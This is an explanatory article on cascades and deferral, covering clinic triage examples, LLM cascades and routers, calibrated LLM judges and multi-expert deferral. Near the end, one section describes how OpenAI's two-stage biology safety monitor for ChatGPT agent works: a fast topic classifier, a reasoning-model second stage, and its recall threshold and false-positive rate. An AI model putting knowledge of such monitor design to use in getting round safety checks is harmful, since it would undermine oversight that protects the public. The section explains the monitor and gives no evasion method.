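About six in every million windows without a face pass all ten stages. The average non-face window is rejected after 1.4 stages, so the detector does little computing on the great majority of windows. Faces have to go through all ten stages, but they are rare, so this adds little computing overall. The design would suit the clinic badly if most of its patients had something to find, because most cases would then have to go through every stage.

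Autio objects that this filtering prevents the user from changing the balance between speed and accuracy without retraining. Typical cascades fix that balance before training. If a clinic later loosened the first stage, the second stage would receive kinds of window that were absent from its training. Autio's experiments with image classifiers support the claim that simple settings can control the balance after training, provided that the first stage, the confidence measures and the rules for passing cases on are suitable.

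### Turning ready-made models into a chain

A clinic can also chain existing models without retraining them. *IDK Cascades* (2017) starts with two trained models, one fast and the other slower but more accurate, and adds a small function that changes some of the fast model's answers to "I don't know". The slower model then handles those cases. The paper also extends the method to chains of more than two models.

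The simplest such function is a confidence threshold. Another uses entropy, the spread of a model's class probabilities:

entropy = −Σ (class probability × log of class probability)

Entropy can distinguish between cases that have the same confidence. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.71, while 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 give 0.93. With a cutoff at 0.80, the fast model would answer the first case and pass on the second. With only two classes, entropy and confidence rank all cases in the same order, so it makes no difference which is used.

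Whichever measure the clinic uses, it needs a threshold for every stage except the last. Treating each pair of neighbouring stages as a separate two-model problem can give the wrong answer.

### Working backwards from the last stage

When the small model passes a photograph on, the larger model may answer it or pass it on again. The value of passing therefore depends on later decisions, which are not yet known. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, derive the best rule with dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backward.

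Let *e*ₜ be the chance that stage *t* would answer wrongly, given the information gathered on the case so far. Let *k*ₜ be the fee for calling stage *t*, expressed as an equivalent number of errors. Let *W*ₜ be the lowest expected loss from stage *t* onwards. Fees the clinic has already paid don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whatever it does next.

The last of *T* stages has to answer, so its loss is just its chance of error:

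*W*ₜ = *e*ₜ when *t* = *T*

Every earlier stage takes the cheaper of its two options, answering now or paying for the next stage and continuing in the best way:

*W*ₜ = the smaller of *e*ₜ and (*k*ₜ₊₁ + average *W*ₜ₊₁)

The average covers everything the next stage might find, weighted by how likely each finding is from what the chain knows at stage *t*. The optimal rule follows directly:

pass the case on when *e*ₜ > *k*ₜ₊₁ + average *W*ₜ₊₁

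With two stages, this is the two-model rule from the previous section, because the second stage can't defer. With three or more stages, the right-hand side includes the chance that a later stage will pass the case to a better reviewer.

Suppose the clinic values an error at 5,000 units. The larger model's fee then equals 0.002 errors and the dermatologist's equals 0.10. Suppose also that the small and larger models each err on 25% of a group of photographs. The larger model errs on 4% of one half and 46% of the other, and its confidence shows which half a photograph is in, but the small model's output does not. The dermatologist errs on 15% of each half.

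The second stage's decision is worked out first, because the small model's decision depends on it. Consulting the dermatologist has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The larger model should therefore answer the half of cases where its error rate is 0.04 and pass on the half where it is 0.46. The small model can then compare the expected loss of answering a case itself with that of passing it on.

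| Who answers | Expected loss per photograph |
|---|---|
| Small model | 0.25 |
| Larger model, every time | 0.002 + 0.25 = 0.252 |
| Dermatologist, every time, after the larger model | 0.002 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.252 |
| Larger model for one half, dermatologist for the other | 0.002 + ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.147 |

A clinic that set its thresholds by comparing the small model with the larger model alone, and then with the dermatologist alone, would leave all these photographs with the small model. The optimal chain passes them all to the larger model, which is no better at diagnosing them but can identify which ones to send to the dermatologist. On 1,000 such photographs, the small model alone makes 250 errors, while the chain makes 95 and uses 500 consultations.

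The thresholds also depend on each other. If the dermatologist's fee rose to 0.40, consulting her would lead to a loss of 0.55, and the larger model should answer the difficult half itself. Passing a photograph to the larger model would then lead to a loss of 0.252, so the small model should keep it. The change in the dermatologist's fee alone would therefore change the right decision at the first stage, two steps earlier.

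Looking ahead can also make a chain defer fewer cases. Liu and colleagues compared a chain of three classifiers with a router that chooses one of the three at the outset. Each call to the second or third classifier added a penalty of 0.05. Using the third classifier therefore added 0.05 for the router but 0.10 for the chain, which had to call the second classifier first. Liu and colleagues calculated the best rule for each system on artificial data with known probabilities, and the chain's rule sent fewer cases to the third classifier than the router's did.

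In practice, a clinic has to estimate the loss from continuing, which it can do with post-hoc rules. It first fits the larger model's rule and records the loss each labelled photograph would incur from that point on. It then fits the small model's rule to predict this loss. This is expensive because the dermatologist would have to review photographs that the finished chain would never send her. Five thousand such reviews would cost 2,500,000 units, more than four times the cost of running the chain on 10,000 photographs.

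### What goes wrong in a chain

Later stages learn from few, unusual cases. If the clinic's larger model trained only on what the small one passed on, it would have 3,000 of 10,000 photographs, and a third model would have 1,000. Suppose 500 of the original labels are unreliable, and both models are unsure about all of those photographs and pass them on. Unreliable labels would then make up 5% of the first training set, 17% of the second and half of the third.

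Liu and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2022) on early-exit networks, which are single deep networks that let easy cases leave through an exit partway along. Training each exit only on the cases allocated to it drastically reduced accuracy. Han and colleagues instead learned a weight for each case at each exit, which encourages an exit to concentrate on the cases it will receive while still learning from the others.

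This result seems to conflict with the fairly good accuracy of delegating classifiers, which also train on such subsets. The difference may arise because delegating classifiers are separate models, whereas the exits of a network share layers and can interfere with one another's training. Training every model on every case makes each model use capacity on cases it will never decide, which joint training is meant to avoid. Cascading compromises by giving the uncertain cases more weight while keeping the rest.

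Stages can also share errors. The calculation for the face detector holds only if every stage removes 70% of the non-faces that earlier stages let through. If every stage mistakes the same 1% of non-face windows for faces, at least 10,000 in every million get through instead of six, however many stages the detector has. Later stages therefore need to be trained on the false alarms of earlier ones or use different information.

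In the clinic, adding a stage can do harm if both models have the same weakness. Suppose a rare form of melanoma was missing from both models' training data. The small model classifies one as benign with a confidence of 0.75 and passes it on, and the larger model classifies it as benign with a confidence of 0.92 and keeps it. Without the larger model, the dermatologist would have seen the photograph. The problem doesn't show up in the larger model's average accuracy of 95% on the cases it keeps, because the rare melanomas are too few to lower that average noticeably.

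A later stage cannot correct a mistake on a case that an earlier stage kept. The small model makes 70 errors on the 7,000 photographs it keeps, so even if the larger model and the dermatologist never erred, the chain would be right on only 99.3% of cases. When each stage can dismiss cases, the losses compound. To find 99% of faces, a ten-stage detector needs stages that each pass about 99.9% of them. Autio similarly concludes that an unsuitable first stage can restrict the available trade-offs between speed and accuracy so severely that no later deferral rule can overcome the restriction.

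Delays add up along the chain, as fees do, and are longest for the hardest cases. Software may add only seconds, but some chains include several people. If a nurse has a one-day queue, a dermatologist a two-day queue and a specialist panel a seven-day queue, a case that ends with the panel waits ten days, three more than if it had gone there directly. The average wait may still be short because the nurse settles most cases, so a clinic should also measure the wait for cases that go furthest along the chain, some of which may be urgent. The clinic can include a waiting cost in *k*ₜ₊₁ along with the fee, but it must then put a price on a day's delay.

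One way to avoid the accumulated cost is to choose the reviewer at the outset, as the router in Liu and colleagues' comparison does. But a router can use only the original input, while later stages of a chain can also use what the earlier stages produced. In the example with the two halves, a router that couldn't tell the halves apart would gain nothing, because only the larger model's confidence separates the photographs that need a dermatologist from the rest.

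### Training the whole chain together

Training a chain one stage at a time is circular, because the second model should be trained for the cases the first passes on, but which cases the first should pass on depends on how good the second becomes. Some methods alternate between fitting the passing rules and training the models. Regol and colleagues (2024) first fit the rules to send each case to the suitable exit that uses the least computation, then retrain the classifiers with each case weighted by its chance of leaving at that exit, and repeat. Liu and colleagues point out that such procedures are not guaranteed to reach the desired balance of accuracy and computation.

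Two papers from 2025 gave guarantees for pairs of classifiers trained together with a rule for choosing between them. *Is the Acquisition Worth the Cost?*, by Regol and colleagues, proved ordinary consistency, and *To Ask or Not to Ask*, by Pugnana and colleagues, proved realisable consistency. Liu and colleagues proved ordinary consistency for a chain of any length.

Their loss makes each decision gradual during training. Instead of a firm choice, every stage except the last has a probability of passing the case on. If the first stage passes it on with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5, the case ends at the three stages with these probabilities:

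first stage: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

second stage: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

third stage: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The chain's loss is the average of the stages' losses, weighted by these probabilities. Each stage's loss is the sum of a classification loss and a term for the fees up to that point. With *K* classes, each classifier gives scores that sum to zero, and each wrong class adds the amount by which its score exceeds −1/(*K* − 1). For three diagnoses, scores of 1 for the correct class and −0.5 for the other two give a classification loss of 0. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, in the same order, give a loss of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The fees are multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.5 here.

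Suppose a case stops at the three stages with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the classification losses are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the accumulated fees are 0, 0.075 and 0.15. The chain's loss is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.075) + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.585. Training can lower this loss by improving the first classifier or by passing the case on more often, and it adjusts both together. A stage that a case rarely reaches has little weight for that case, so training fits each classifier mainly to the cases it is likely to decide. After training, each case stops at the first stage whose probability of passing it on is below one half.

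For a chain of *T* stages, Liu and colleagues bound the distance from the best result:

excess errors and fees ≤ 2^(*T* − 1) × (*K* − 1) × excess training loss

For three stages and three classes the factor is 8, and for ten stages it is 1,024. A long chain therefore needs to come extremely close to the minimum before the bound is useful. The factor can't be improved in general, because cases exist that approach it, in which every stage is evenly split between stopping and passing. The bound is much tighter when the decisions are firmer. If every stage's probability of passing a case on is below 0.1 or above 0.9, the factor for ten stages falls to about 5.

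The proof assumes each stage has all the relevant information that earlier stages had. This is true if the larger model reads the same photograph in more detail, but not if a nurse takes a patient's history and doesn't send it on with the case.

On artificial data, networks trained with this loss learned rules close to the optimal ones. Liu and colleagues report that, in tests with language models of three sizes, the loss led to a lower total of errors and costs than the established methods they compared, some of which trained the parts separately and some together. They acknowledge that training everything jointly can require a lot of computing, and that this loss can be harder to minimise than a logarithmic one. The analysis treats the information that reaches each classifier as fixed, so it doesn't cover a clinic that retrains the underlying models at the same time.

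Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the router, the rule for passing cases on, is harder to learn than the classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy levelled off early in training, while the router needed far more labelled cases. They therefore propose a correction that uses unlabelled cases, so far only for a router that chooses a classifier at the outset. The method groups similar cases, takes provisional labels from the strongest classifier, and uses a smaller set of true labels to correct for that classifier's errors. The router changes its choice for a group only if a confidence interval indicates that the alternative is at least as good. With 2,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled artificial cases, the correction fixed 10.65% of routing errors and introduced 1.45% new ones. Liu and colleagues think the method could extend to chains, where each stage has its own rule to learn and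 later stages have fewer cases to learn from.

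## How do language-model systems escalate uncertain cases?

A language model writes a reply to a patient one token at a time, and it gives a probability for each token it picks rather than for each class in a fixed list. A 40-token reply comes with 40 probabilities, but none of them is the probability that the reply is correct. A system that escalates uncertain replies therefore has to build its own confidence score. It can use the token probabilities, the agreement between several replies to the same question, the confidence the model states in words, or a separate scorer trained on past answers.

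### Why long answers look uncertain

The most direct way to apply Chow's rule to a language model is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in its reply, which gives the model's probability of writing exactly that reply. Programs usually add the logarithms instead, which ranks replies in the same order. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and each extra token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

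Suppose the clinic's small model writes three replies. Reply A is the single token "Yes". Reply B is a routine instruction. Reply C is an instruction as long as Reply B, in which the model gives every token a high probability except the dose.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average log | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One token at 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| B | Twenty tokens at 0.95 | −1.03 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
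| C | Nineteen tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | −2.49 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks B as less certain than A, although the model was much surer of every token in B. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this, but then C ranks as more certain than A, because its nineteen easy tokens raise the average despite the doubtful dose. Using the lowest token probability escalates C first, then A, then B.

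Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, tested these scores on FLAN-T5, a family of fairly small language models, with the Base version deferring to the Large one. On French-to-English translation, the sum deferred too many long translations and the average too many short ones. Length was still somewhat useful as a signal, because the longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over, and a larger model could improve on those.

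Neither the sum nor the average was reliable across tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the sum gave an area under the deferral curve 13% lower than random deferral did, while the average gave one 4% higher. On questions in Swahili, the sum was 10% better than random deferral and the average was 5% worse. Quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability, did well on some tasks, but none did well on all of them.

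Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small network to combine the quantiles, the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, its training target was 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. This post-hoc rule was the most consistent, beating random by 15% on TriviaQA and 5% on the Swahili questions. Adding information from an early layer of the large model helped further on several classification tasks, but it requires running part of the large model on every case.

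They expected their findings to apply to decoder-only models, the design most chat models use, but didn't test this. They also note that training on human feedback can make a model less well calibrated, so token probabilities may be a poorer guide in a chat model than in FLAN-T5.

### Agreement, stated confidence and trained scorers

Token probabilities also don't account for different sentences that mean the same thing. A model that is 90% sure a patient should return in two weeks may give about 45% to "Come back in two weeks" and 45% to "Please return in a fortnight", which makes it look unsure. Semantic entropy, a method Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023, samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning and adds up the probabilities within each group.

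A simpler version counts how many of the sampled replies agree. Agreement-Based Cascading (Kolawole and colleagues, 2025) needs no training and escalates a question when the answers from a group of models differ. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) adapted it to a single small model by comparing several of that model's responses. The extra samples reduce the savings. If a reply from the large model costs ten times as much as one from the small model, five small-model samples cost half as much as the reply they are meant to avoid. Checking for agreement also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

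Asking a model how sure it is takes almost no extra computation, but the evidence for doing so is weak, at least for older models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-4-turbo was asked which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and how confident it was. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while its token probability had an AUROC of 0.64. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that stated confidence was a worse guide than token probabilities, even when the probabilities came from a weaker model.

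A trained scorer reads the question and the finished answer and estimates whether the answer is right. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it can be used with a model whose provider returns only text. Training it requires questions with known answers. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made such a scorer from DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of those it scored.

FrugalGPT is an early example of a cascade built from commercial language models. For one dataset, the task was to infer from a news headline whether the price of gold was going up or down. The system learned to call GPT-J first and accept its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it called J1-Large, and it called GPT-4 only if the score for J1-Large's answer was not above 0.37. This cost 80% less than sending everything to GPT-4, and accuracy was 1.5% higher because the cheaper models were sometimes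 right where GPT-4 was wrong. The paper's best-known claim, a saving of up to 98% at the accuracy of the best single model, depends on the prices of March 2023, when GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as GPT-J for the same input text.

### Routers and cascades

A system with several language models can use a router, which picks one of them at the outset, or a cascade, which calls the cheap one first. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the prices of the small and large models, and *D* the share of questions that the large model answers. The average cost per question is:

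router: cost of the routing step + (1 − *D*) × *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂

cascade: *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂

With prices of 1 and 10 units and *D* = 0.3, the cascade costs 4.0 units, and the router costs 3.7 units plus the routing step, which is usually cheap.

A cascade's savings shrink quickly when questions are hard. At *D* = 0.8 the cascade costs 9 units, only a tenth less than sending everything to the large model, and above 0.9 it costs more. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* raises this objection to cascades under a strict budget, because small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure means paying for a full answer from the large one.

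Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derive the best rule for each design and then combine the two. Their router estimates the quality of each model's answer to the question and the price of getting it, and chooses the model with the highest value of:

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

λ is the amount of quality that one unit of cost is worth, and the user sets it so that average spending matches the budget. If two models tie, the router may choose between them at random, in proportions that use exactly the whole budget.

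A cascade applies the same formula to sequences of models. The cost of a sequence is the sum of its models' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of its best answer. This assumes that the system can identify the best of several answers. After each answer, the system updates its estimates and compares stopping with every possible continuation.

Earlier cascades decided whether to call another model by comparing the current answer's estimated quality with a threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this is optimal only if three conditions hold: costs are the same for every question, the estimated quality of the models not yet called is also the same for every question, and a sequence of models is exactly as good as its last model. The second condition resembles the case of a second model with constant accuracy, where the first model's confidence was enough to decide when to defer.

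Cascade routing combines routing with cascading, and it can start with any model and call any other next. In one example, the small model has a cost of 0.5 and an estimated quality of 0.5, the large model has a cost of 1 and an estimated quality of 0.8, and λ is 0.1.

| Models called | Estimated quality | Total cost | Quality − 0.1 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
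| Both | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.65 |

The system calls the large model first, which an ordinary cascade can't do, and usually stops there. But if the large model's answer looks so poor that its estimated quality drops to 0.1, stopping is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while calling the small model as well is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The system therefore calls the small model and returns its answer. A router couldn't switch models after seeing the first answer. At λ = 1, where money matters more, the system would call the small model first, as in an ordinary cascade.

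The number of possible combinations of models doubles with each model added. Dekoninck and colleagues shorten the search by proving that if one model lowers the value of a combination, the system can ignore every larger combination that contains that combination.

### What the gains depend on

The advantage of any of these designs depends on how well the system estimates quality. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on RouterBench, a collection of questions with answers from eleven models. They added different amounts of random noise to the true quality and cost of each answer. The scores below are areas under the curve of quality against cost, in percent. The baseline only mixes single models in fixed proportions.

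| Method | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Router | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Threshold cascade | 84.5 | 69.8 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 |

The threshold cascade did worse than the baseline when the estimates were noisy. Routers were most sensitive to noise in the estimates made before a model answers, and cascades to noise in those made afterwards. A cascade is worth the extra computation only if seeing an answer substantially improves the estimate.

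The two designs therefore suit different tasks. On a mixture of mathematics and programming questions, where the type of question indicated which specialist model to use, the router scored 58.2 and the threshold cascade 47.0. Checking answers afterwards suits SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults, because a program can run tests on a proposed repair. With ten models, cascade routing scored 54.1 on SWE-Bench and the router 40.5. That experiment used the benchmark's own tests, but a programmer with a new fault has to write tests first. On ordinary question-answering tasks, where the only estimates came from features such as token probabilities, cascade routing outscored the other strategies by at most 1.2 points.

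Larger comparisons found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router, and 91.6 for a hypothetical router that always picked a model with the right answer if there was one. Routers probably can't close all of the gap between 71.9 and 91.6, because with many models, one will often be right by luck.

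Cascades have done somewhat better than single models in recent tests, though they don't always cost less. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trained a cascade by reinforcement learning on a pool of 13 models. At the setting that most favoured quality, the cascade's average score was 68.8, which was 3.7 points above GPT-5, the strongest single model in the pool. The cascade's total cost was also higher than GPT-5's.

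*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades chosen from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than using a single model. Bouchard also simulated confidence scores to see when a third model is worth adding. When the scores had a high AUROC and reflected only whether the current model was right, longer cascades were more accurate on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even with the same AUROC. As with two fixed models, the benefit of escalating depends on how much better the next model would do than the current one.

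### Judges that answer only when they are sure enough

Developers often compare two chatbots by asking a language model which of their answers people would prefer. This model judge costs much less than human raters, but its choices can differ from theirs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues let a judge decide a pair only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

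The user chooses two numbers. The first, α, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the pairs that the system judges. The second, δ, is the acceptable risk that the calibration itself goes wrong. The promise is then:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least 1 − α of the pairs it judges

The method sets the threshold using a calibration set of pairs that people have already compared. It starts with a very high threshold and counts how many pairs the judge would decide and how many of those decisions would disagree with people's. From these two counts, it calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true disagreement rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ. It lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation until the bound exceeds α, then keeps the previous threshold.

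Here is an invented example for one judge, with α and δ both at 10%.

| Threshold | Pairs judged | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | About 7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | About 9% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | About 11% |

The method selects 0.90. A developer who looked only at the observed rate would have chosen 0.85, where it is 8.7%, but 300 pairs are too few to rule out a true rate above the 10% target. Even a judge with no disagreements needs at least 22 pairs to pass, because a judge that is wrong 10% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting 21 in a row right.

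For a chain, the method calibrates the first judge on all the pairs and each later judge only on the pairs that the earlier ones passed on. It also divides δ by the number of judges. With three judges and δ = 10%, each has a 3.3% risk of a bad threshold, so the risk of at least one bad threshold is at most 10%. If all the thresholds are good, the chain's disagreement rate is an average of rates that are each at most α, so it can't exceed α.

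The guarantee holds with any confidence score, but a poor score leaves the judge with few pairs to decide. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities greatly overstated how often people would agree with it. Their replacement, simulated annotators, shows the judge a few examples of one person's past preferences and asks it to predict that person's choice. It repeats this with other people's examples and averages the probabilities. With five simulated people and five examples each, the average gap between confidence and agreement on one dataset fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Most of this improvement didn't depend on real people's preferences, since the gap still fell to 0.11 and the AUROC rose to 0.71 when the examples had random labels.

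### How well the guarantee held

Jung and colleagues tested a chain that went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, with δ set to 10%. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test pairs 1,000 times and counted how often the chain met its target.

| Task | Target agreement | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of forum posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
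| Real chatbot conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J, a test set for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

The chain met the target in just over 90% of runs, as the theory predicts. With its threshold set from the observed rate alone, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only 47.5% of runs on the summaries and 54.4% on the conversations. When it had to judge every conversation, it agreed with people on about 78% of them and never reached 85%.

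Meeting the guarantee leaves more than a third of the conversations and more than half of the Auto-J pairs without a verdict. Savings also depend on how many simulated annotators are used to compute the confidence score. With one, the chain cost 0.66 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo judgement of every conversation. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much and judged only 2.3 percentage points more of the pairs. For a target of 80%, a chain without GPT-4-turbo cost about an eighth as much as that model and judged 68.3% of the pairs. These prices and judges are from 2024, so a developer would need to measure coverage and cost again with current models.

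The proof assumes that the calibration pairs and future pairs are independent draws from the same source. This assumption fails if, for instance, a developer calibrates the judge on old chatbots and then uses it to compare new ones. Jung and colleagues tested this case by using different chatbots in the calibration and test sets. The chain still met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, though it judged fewer pairs. The result is encouraging for new chatbots, but the test didn't cover a change in what users ask about. The method also assumes that disagreement generally becomes more common as the threshold falls.

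Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to average agreement with people over all the pairs the system judges. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of casual conversations and 65% of medical ones meets a 90% target if five sixths of the judged pairs are casual. A clinic concerned with medical conversations should calibrate on medical pairs alone.

Passing the remaining pairs to people doesn't always settle them. Jung and colleagues had three to five people compare each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of the raters chose the majority answer on pairs that the chain judged, and 82% did on pairs that it didn't. Some of the unjudged pairs are therefore matters of taste, on which a single human rater could also disagree with the majority.

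Later work keeps the calibrated threshold and changes other parts of the method. *SCOPE* (2026) runs the judge on each pair in both orders and combines the results, because the order can affect which answer a judge favours. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), a judge that is uncertain returns both answers as possible winners, and the pair goes to a human rater. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to larger sets of candidates.

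### A two-stage safety monitor

Companies also use cascades to check what their models produce. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one for biological content in ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its user. This monitor supplements the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

The first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to the second stage, a slower reasoning model. This model compares the content with a list of categories that runs from general scientific explanation to help with weapons, and decides whether the user may see the response. The monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output.

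The first stage escalates messages based on their topic rather than uncertainty, so it will pass on even a message it classifies as biology with complete certainty. Like the face detector's early stages, it can only dismiss a case or pass it on.

Its costs follow the cascade formula, because the fast classifier runs on everything and the reasoning model runs only on the escalated share. OpenAI set the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In its test, about a quarter of the content the classifier flagged was unrelated to biology, and each such case uses the reasoning model unnecessarily. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content at lower precision, and it accepts that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

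The two models in this cascade decide about each message without passing it to a person, who would have little time to read it while the user waits. Human reviewers, including experts in biological threats, work alongside automated systems to examine conversations for signs of misuse and to ban accounts. Their decisions therefore concern a user's account rather than a single uncertain message. Biology experts also labelled the examples on which OpenAI tested the second stage.

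## Which of several reviewers should get a deferred case?

A clinic with several doctors has to decide who reads a deferred photograph as well as whether to defer it. The best rule treats the classifier as one more candidate alongside the doctors. For each photograph, it picks the candidate with the lowest total of:

chance of error + fee

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for deferring when there are no fees. The classifier keeps a case if its highest class probability is at least as high as every reviewer's chance of being right. Otherwise, it passes the case to the reviewer most likely to be right.

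In this invented example, the clinic has three doctors and two kinds of lesion. Fees are in errors, as before.

| Candidate | Fee | Error rate, pigmented | Total | Error rate, unpigmented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Senior dermatologist | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.20** |
| Junior dermatologist | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.13** | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| General practitioner | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

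The senior dermatologist makes the fewest errors on both kinds of lesion, but pigmented lesions go to the junior dermatologist, who is nearly as accurate and costs half as much. The general practitioner gets no cases, although she would make fewer errors than the classifier on both kinds.

The clinic has to estimate the error rates, and a longer list of candidates makes estimation errors more harmful. Suppose 20 doctors are each right on 80% of some kind of case, and the clinic has 25 past decisions from each. The best record among the 20 will average about 93% by luck alone. If the clinic trusts that record, it will send these cases to that doctor instead of a classifier that is right on 85% of them, and accuracy on them will fall by five percentage points.

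### One output for every reviewer

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) extended the extra-class method to several reviewers by giving each one a separate "defer" output. The loss then rewards the correct class and every reviewer who was right:

loss = −log(output for the correct class) − Σ [reviewer j right] × log(output for reviewer j)

The ideal outputs are again the class probabilities and the reviewers' chances of being right, but divided by 1 + U, where U is the sum of the reviewers' chances. The loss is still consistent, but the outputs get closer together as the team grows. In the earlier example with one reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the ideal outputs were 0.34 for "benign" and 0.46 for "defer". With eight such reviewers, they are 0.08 for "benign" and 0.11 for each reviewer. The best decision is the same, but the network has to learn a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.12.

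Montreuil and colleagues point out a second problem, which arises during training. If six of eight reviewers are right on a case, training has to lower seven terms of the loss instead of one, so the case has seven times as much influence on the network as it would in ordinary training. Cases that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so easy cases dominate training, and cases where the choice between classifier and reviewer is close have too little influence.

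Later losses fix one problem but leave or introduce another. PiCCE, a 2026 method, rewards only the reviewer with the highest output among those who are correct. If two dermatologists with outputs of 0.30 and 0.25 both recognise a melanoma, training raises the first output and lowers the second, so the first dermatologist has a larger lead on the next such case. A specialist who is right on both common and rare cases can therefore lose out to a colleague whose output started slightly higher. In a simulation built to provoke this, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that both could handle.

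A 2025 loss by Mao and colleagues is 1 minus the sum of the outputs for the correct class and all the correct reviewers. It has a consistency guarantee, but on a single case it doesn't favour one correct option over another, and it gives a very weak training signal when the network's outputs for all of them are small. The asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues estimates the right quantities. But each reviewer's estimate depends on the class scores, so errors in all the reviewers' estimates interfere with the classifier's training. The one-vs-all loss avoids this interference, though its class probabilities need not add up to 1.

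Montreuil and colleagues proposed a decoupled surrogate in April 2026 that estimates the two kinds of quantity separately. The class probabilities come from a softmax over the classes alone, and each reviewer has a yes-or-no output, u, like the one in the one-vs-all loss:

loss = −log(probability of the correct class) − w × Σ [log u for each reviewer who was right, log(1 − u) for each who was wrong]

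The weight w sets how much the reviewers' terms count in the loss. Suppose w is 1, the network gives the correct class 0.62, and it gives three reviewers 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. If the first two reviewers were right and the third wrong, the loss is 0.48 + 0.11 + 0.36 + 0.51 = 1.46. Training adjusts each reviewer's output according to that reviewer's own record, regardless of how many others were right. If w is at least ¼, the system's excess error is at most 2.83 times the square root of the excess training loss, however many reviewers there are. For the original extra-class loss, the corresponding factor is 8.1 with 32 reviewers.

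Their main image test used CIFAR-10 and simulated reviewers whose knowledge overlapped heavily, so that extra reviewers added little. These are some of the system accuracies:

| Method | 8 reviewers | 16 reviewers | 32 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled surrogate | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
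| Mao and colleagues' loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

The gain over having no reviewers is about one point, while the three other methods shown did worse than the classifier alone. The decoupled surrogate also had the highest system accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 real annotators from CIFAR10H. In a third test, the task was to predict forest types from map data, and the reviewers were five other models. The system was right on 93.4% of cases and its own classifier on 94.1%, which suggests that the rule deferred cases it should have kept.

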